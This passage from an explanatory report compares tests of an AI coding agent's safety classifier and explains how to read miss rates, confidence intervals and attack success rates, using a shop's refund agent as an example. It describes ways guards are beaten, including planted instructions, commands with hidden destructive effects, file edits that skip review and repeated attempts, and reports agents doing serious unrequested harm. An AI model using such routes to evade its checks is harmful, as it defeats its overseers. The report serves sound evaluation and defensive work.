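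In the same article, Anthropic compares manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model then rated how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

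This comparison uses real work, but the users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its rate would look lower without any reduction in harm.

### October 2026: commands that do more than they appear to

The last test comes from Singapore Management University. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a harmless-looking command starts a program that does something else. In one case, the user asks the agent to update a database. The command updates it but also deletes three tables, and nothing in the command's text shows the deletion.

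Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each with a safe twin that had the same request, files and command and differed only in the code inside the program. A guard that reads only the conversation and the command cannot tell the two apart. Auto mode blocked the crucial command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the same share of the safe ones. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks.

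They also ran a broader benchmark of 682 tasks in which carrying out a legitimate request carelessly would do damage. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval, although the software around the agent also differed between the two setups.

These figures don't quite describe the product customers use, because Wu and colleagues ran the official Claude Code program, version 2.1.288, with an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, as the classifier and a model from another company as the agent. The test therefore covers auto mode's design and rules with a different model making the judgments. A better model might have judged the 682 tasks more accurately, but it would have had the same difficulty with the twins unless it could learn what the hidden code did.

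Wu and colleagues also have a competing guard to promote, called Caper. It first runs each command in a copy of the workspace, shows a model the resulting changes, and undoes them if the model objects. When Caper replaced the classifier within Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% in the tasks with hidden effects and from 14.8% to 10.0% in the broader set. Because everything else stayed the same, this is good evidence that observing effects helps. But Wu and colleagues built the hidden-effects tasks, on which Caper did best, and they point out that neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper. Caper also can't undo anything that has left the computer, so it needs a sandbox that blocks the network.

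### Why the results can all be true

The tests differed in nearly everything except the name of the guard.

| Test | Who ran it | Who paid | Version | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | Anthropic | Classifier on Sonnet 4.6 | How often does it err on real work and on simulated leaks? | 0.4% false blocks; 17% and 5.7% misses |
| April | Ji and colleagues | The researchers or their funders | As of April 2026 | Does it respect the limits of an ambiguous request? | 81.0% misses |
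| July | Apollo Research | Anthropic doesn't say | Before and after repairs | Do the repairs work on unfamiliar attacks? | Misses fell from 12% to 7% |
| July | Trajectory Labs | Anthropic | 2.1.205 | Can planted instructions cause harm? | 0 of 720 attacks succeeded per model |
| August | A research vendor and Anthropic | Anthropic | Not specified | Does it catch more than a person does? | 89% caught, against 13.6% |
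| October | Wu and colleagues | The researchers or their funders | 2.1.288 with another classifier model | Does it stop effects that the command doesn't reveal? | Harm in 62.7% of tasks |

A miss rate is an average over the forbidden actions in a particular test set. The same classifier can catch nearly every attempt to wipe a disk and very few attempts to cancel the wrong person's job, so its miss rate depends on how many of each the testers include. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81.0% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to a fundamentally different workload, and they don't fault Anthropic's measurement.

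Their data make it possible to separate two parts of that gap. If u is the share of forbidden actions that never reach the classifier and m is the classifier's miss rate on the rest, then:

overall miss rate = u + (1 − u) × m

In their test, 51 of the 142 forbidden actions were file edits that the classifier did not review, so the unreviewed share (u) is 35.9%. The classifier missed 70.3% of the actions it did review (m), which brings the overall miss rate to 81.0%. Both the missing coverage and the hard cases contributed to that rate. If the classifier had missed only 17% of the actions it reviewed, the overall rate would still have been about 47%, because of the edits. If it had instead reviewed the edits and missed the same share of them as of the other actions, the rate would have been about 70%.

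The false-block rates differ for a similar reason. Most of an employee's tool calls are far from any limit, while Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and left out calls that only read files. The classifier would probably make more mistakes on their test.

Trajectory Labs' result of zero is an attack success rate, so it includes attacks that the models ignored and the classifier never had to judge. A guard with a miss rate of 17%, or even 81%, could be part of a system that resisted all 720 attempts. The October result is a different measure because it counts tasks that ended in harm instead of individual decisions.

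The August comparison is also compatible with the poor April results. Auto mode can be much better than a tired person at spotting an obviously dangerous command and still be poor at working out whose job the user meant. Ji and colleagues didn't test human approvers, who might also have done badly on the same requests.

### What the case can say about independence

Each test produced something the others didn't. Only Anthropic had a large sample of its employees' ordinary work, and it could read the classifier's reasoning closely enough to find that most misses were errors about consent. Apollo's retest provided evidence that a fix also worked against new attacks. Trajectory Labs tested a competitor's guard on the same scenarios, and the study of paid testers measured the alternative most users had.

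Anthropic had already disclosed that project edits skip the classifier. Ji and colleagues measured the consequences, showing how often an agent can end up on this unreviewed route without an attacker leading it there. Wu and colleagues used twins to show that the classifier has trouble with hidden effects because of what it can observe, and that making it stricter wouldn't help much.

The two university teams chose their own questions and published high failure rates, while the tests that Anthropic ran or ordered mostly came out well. But the cases, the version, the models and the definition of failure changed along with the assessor, and six tests are too few to show how much of the pattern is due to independence.

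Workload and independence aren't entirely separate explanations, either, because whoever controls a test's scope also chooses the workload. A maker might never think of testing its guard on vague requests about other people's jobs, or might prefer not to publish the answer. But Anthropic did publish an unflattering 17%, along with a description of its design that helped outsiders decide what to test. Outsiders also have reasons to prefer certain questions, since a high failure rate attracts attention to a paper, and a team with a rival guard will naturally study the cases its own guard handles well.

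Ji and colleagues have made their code public, so Anthropic could easily run the same requests on the same version of the guard. If it got a similar miss rate, who ran the test would matter little once the cases were fixed. Testing whether independence changes the choice of cases would take more work. Several teams, some hired by the maker and some self-funded, would each have to design their own test, given the same version, stated claim, access and budget. Someone would then have to compare which root causes each team found and which of them it published.

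## Reading a test report and deciding whether to rely on the guard

The furniture shop now has the outside team's report. According to its summary, the guard stopped 95% of unjustified refunds. The shop manager needs more than that figure to decide whether to let the agent issue refunds on its own.

### A reading order

The details that give the figure its meaning could be anywhere in the report. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid and transparent AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". It saves time to start with whatever could make the rest irrelevant:

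1. The claim. If it excludes the spreadsheet and the shop's agent can edit the spreadsheet, no result further down will help.
2. The version and settings. A single setting can matter a great deal. In Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 5, attacks on the older Opus 4.8 in coding tasks succeeded 7.03% of the time with extended thinking on and 17.44% with it off.
3. The sample. The manager needs the number of cases, their origin, and whether the guard's developers had seen them.
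4. The unit counted. A percentage can refer to attempts, scenarios, actions or whole tasks.
5. The baseline. This is the result for the same attacks on the same agent without the guard.
6. The attempts per scenario, and whether the attackers could revise their attacks between attempts.
7. The omissions, such as excluded runs or missing protections. In one comparison in the system card, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested competitors' models through public services that may have had some.
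8. Who could edit the report. If the maker could remove findings, the absence of bad news means less.

### What a percentage counts

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios, using an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each. Without safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. Two makers whose products performed identically could therefore report 0.56% and 32.5% if one counted attempts and the other counted scenarios.

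The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added its scanner for planted instructions to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt rose from eight to eleven.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such mismatches to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. They argue that a comparison of attack success rates is sound only if the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing and each test measures its quantity accurately.

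The second condition can fail when a language model does the scoring. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts really succeed. The scoring model correctly counts eight of them but also counts 2% of the 990 failures, about 20, as successes. The reported attack success rate is then 2.8% instead of 1%, and most of the counted successes are scoring errors. Checking the payment provider's statement avoids this problem.

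It also matters what the denominator counts. In *Agent libOS*, Zhang (2026) tested a runtime that checks an agent's actions and found that 0 of 119 effects were unauthorized. The 119 includes only effects that took place, not the forbidden actions that the runtime stopped, so this result isn't a miss rate. The results by task are easier to interpret. All 33 scripted tasks passed the safety check with the full runtime, but only 13 passed with a simple wrapper in its place.

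### Nine misses in 52

Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode came from about nine misses in 52 dangerous actions. Another 52 actions from the same source would probably have given a different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose range includes the true rate in about 95% of such samples.

The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and works badly for small samples. If a test finds no misses, the interval shrinks to a point at zero, which implies certainty that the guard never misses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that with 100 cases, textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends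 Wilson for yes-or-no results.

For a measured rate p in n cases, the Wilson interval is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Here p = 9/52 = 0.173 and n = 52, so:

- z²/(2n) = 3.84/104 = 0.037
- the square root is √(0.00275 + 0.00036) = 0.0557, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.109
- 1 + z²/n = 1.074
- the interval is (0.210 ± 0.109)/1.074, or 9.4% to 29.7%

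Auto mode might therefore miss anywhere from fewer than one in ten such actions to almost three in ten. With ten times as many cases, 90 misses in 520 actions, the rate would be the same but the interval would be only about three times narrower, running from about 14% to 21%.

The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It doesn't correct for biases in how Anthropic collected and used the 52 cases.

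Readers can't calculate a confidence interval for a miss rate without knowing the number of attacks. Anthropic didn't give that number for Apollo Research's tests of auto mode, where the initial miss rate was 12%. The interval would be 7% to 20% if the guard missed 12 of 100 attacks, but 10% to 14% if it missed 120 of 1,000.

### What zero successes rule out

Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against every Claude model in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is r and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − r)⁷²⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper bound:

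r = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) = 0.42%

If the rate were any higher, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer (3/720 = 0.42%).

But ten runs of one scenario are not ten different attacks. If a model that ignores a planted instruction once will always ignore it, the other nine runs add no information. In that case there are only 72 independent results:

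r = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) = 4.1%

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed set of test items from performance on the wider population of similar items, and the bound that applies depends on which of these the reader wants to know. For the 72 scenarios, the average success rate is probably below 0.42%, provided that repeated runs vary independently. For other scenarios of the same kind, the bound is between 0.42% and 4.1%, depending on how similar runs of the same scenario are.

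A common approximation counts 720 runs, ten per scenario, as 720/(1 + 9ρ) independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ρ = 0.5, this is 131 runs and the bound is 2.3%. We can't estimate ρ from a test with no successes, but other tests provide some evidence. Anthropic's system card describes a test of computer use with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. If successful prompt injections usually cluster by scenario like this, the bound for the Trajectory Labs test is closer to 4% than to 0.4%.

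Neither bound covers attacks unlike those in the set, such as the one Johann Rehberger reported. An attacker also looks for the guard's weakest point and has no reason to use a typical scenario.

Tests with fewer runs rule out much less, even when every run is safe. Zhang also ran 12 workflows with a real language model. In one kind of workflow, the agent had to ignore a planted instruction from a customer and issue a single partial refund. All 12 runs were safe, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the unsafe rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%. Zhang correctly describes these as results for one configuration, not estimates of a general rate.

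### What the guard adds

Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded on average. At that rate, the chance of seeing no success in 720 attempts is:

(1 − 0.0009)⁷²⁰ = 52%

If the attempts were independent, a guard that did nothing would therefore have scored a perfect zero for a given model about half the time. So the test provides little evidence of what auto mode contributed.

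Anthropic's system card reports a more informative comparison, from an in-house test of 129 browser scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. If auto mode made no difference, attacks that succeeded in a scenario under only one of the two conditions would be equally likely to do so with or without auto mode. The chance that they would succeed only without it in all 11 scenarios is then 1/2¹¹, or 1 in 2,048.

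The same calculation is much weaker for Trajectory Labs' test. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if those two were in different scenarios, the chance of both occurring without auto mode would be 1 in 4.

The browser test measures the combined effect of the classifier that judges tool calls and the scanner for planted instructions, because the agent had neither when it ran without safeguards. Claude Cowork, the product in the test, always uses the scanner, and a customer who already has it would gain less by switching on auto mode than the test suggests.

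If a baseline is already close to zero, the shop can ask for a test of the guard alone.

### One attempt and many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2%, the chance of at least one success is 3% after 15 attempts, 18% after 100 and 86% after 1,000. An attacker who can send the office agent a thousand emails will therefore probably succeed, even though almost every email fails.

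Real attempts are rarely independent of one another. Anthropic's system card includes results from a benchmark of 1,130 planted instructions that people wrote in a competition organised with the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark for an older model. The table compares the measured rates with those expected if attempts were independent.

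| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older) | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

Every measured rate is below the prediction. Rounding doesn't explain the difference for Opus 5, since even a single-attempt rate of 0.15% would predict 2.2%.

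The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If scenario i has success rate pᵢ, the overall chance of at least one success in k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ across the scenarios. This average is never higher than the value the formula gives for the average success rate, because extra attempts add little in scenarios where attacks succeed early or never succeed.

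The computer-use test is an extreme case. If all 14 scenarios had shared the average success rate of 0.54%, an attacker with 200 attempts at each would have succeeded in about nine of them. The attacker succeeded in only one, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. The average understates the risk for someone whose agent does that kind of work, because at 7.5% per attempt, an attacker has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

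The figures in the table may be too low for a determined attacker, who would revise each attack instead of drawing from a fixed collection. They may also be too high for an attacker whose failures are noticed, since, as Anthropic points out, repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. The shop can suspend a customer's automatic refunds after, say, three refusals, though an attacker with many accounts would get more attempts.

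### Flaws that nobody found

If two teams search the same guard separately, the shop can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many root causes remain undiscovered, which it can't do from miss rates. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to 1896, when Petersen used it to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord.

Suppose one team finds 12 root causes in the shop's guard and another finds 10, with six in both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 10 findings are half of the total, the total is 20:

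estimated total = (found by team 1 × found by team 2) / found by both = 12 × 10/6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different root causes, so about four remain undiscovered. The in-house test can use the same estimate, with the list of planted defects in place of one team's findings.

The estimate assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, some flaws are easy for everybody. Suppose the guard really has 30 root causes, 10 of them easy and 20 hard. The first team finds eight easy and four hard ones, and the second finds seven easy and three hard ones. If chance alone determines which ones within each group, the expected overlap is:

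8 × 7/10 + 4 × 3/20 = 5.6 + 0.6 = 6.2

The teams would again report 12 and 10 findings with about six in common, and the formula would again give about 20. But about 14 root causes would remain unseen rather than four. A shared blind spot has the same effect. If neither team knows about the nightly payout, flaws there can't appear in either list, and the formula doesn't count them.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on the refund tool and the other on the spreadsheet, their findings will overlap little even if they have found nearly everything. The estimate also depends heavily on which findings are judged to share a root cause. With five in common instead of six, the estimated total rises to 24, and with seven it falls to 17.

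Using more test teams can improve the estimate of unseen flaws. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates in software inspection. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models that account for differences in how hard bugs are to find and how skilled testers are. No model can count flaws that no tester is able to find, so the shop should treat an estimate of four unseen flaws as a reason to expect at least a few more.

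For failures without an attacker, testers can also estimate the chance that the next session shows a new type of failure. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If testers replay 1,000 real sessions and four types of failure each appear once, the chance is about 4/1,000, or 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often testers check it, so they can stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough. In its basic form, the method assumes that the sessions are a random sample of real use, so it doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately creates unusual ones.

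### Deciding for the office agent

The shop's report shows 15 misses in 300 unjustified refunds, which gives a Wilson interval of 3.1% to 8.1%. If 40 such refunds averaging €60 reach the guard each month, then at the upper end it would approve about three of them, worth just under €200. The shop can compare this with the cost of having someone check every refund. But a customer who discovers a story that gets past the guard will use it again, so the shop should also set a fixed daily limit on the total refunded.

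This reasoning doesn't work for actions that the shop can't undo and whose damage has no natural limit, such as sending the customer database to a stranger. To show with 95% confidence that such an attack succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success (3/0.0001), and the result still wouldn't cover new kinds of attack. It is better to make the action impossible or to require a separate approval each time. Zhang's runtime requires a person to approve each destructive operation on a code repository separately. Since people approve most of what they see, approval should supplement a fixed rule.

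A sandbox can block whole groups of actions, but it takes work to maintain. Anthropic notes that users must configure it for each new capability and that anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. The office agent needs the network to reach the payment provider, so narrower permissions may be easier for the shop.

Test results also go out of date. Zhang discards the affected results whenever someone corrects the code during a round of tests. The shop should also discard results when the agent's model changes, even if the guard hasn't, because switching models can change how many attacks the guard has to stop. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios with Opus 4.8 and in 11 with Opus 5, both with extended thinking.

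| Action | Evidence that suffices | When to add a sandbox or narrower permissions | Changes that require a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as correcting an address in an order file with a version history | An in-house test of the current version, an acceptable false-block rate, and a successful trial of restoring a file | If the file can trigger something else, as the refund spreadsheet does, remove the agent's access to it | A new tool or folder, or a change to how the shop keeps old versions |
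| Costly but limited, such as a refund of up to €100 to the original card | An outside test with full counts, a tolerable loss at the upper end of the miss-rate interval, and no known way around the €100 limit | If the possible loss is too high, lower the limit or cap daily refunds; if a route avoids the guard, close it before using the agent | A new version of the guard, its rules or its judging model; a new agent model; a new way to pay refunds; a new refund policy |
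| Irreversible, such as sending out customer data, deleting the only copy of a record or paying an unknown card | No miss rate suffices; the shop needs a fixed rule or a missing permission that skilled testers with source code could not get around, plus a person's approval for any exception | Always; block unknown network destinations, and give the agent no permission to delete records or change payment details | Any of the changes above, and any change to accounts, permissions, network settings or the approval step |
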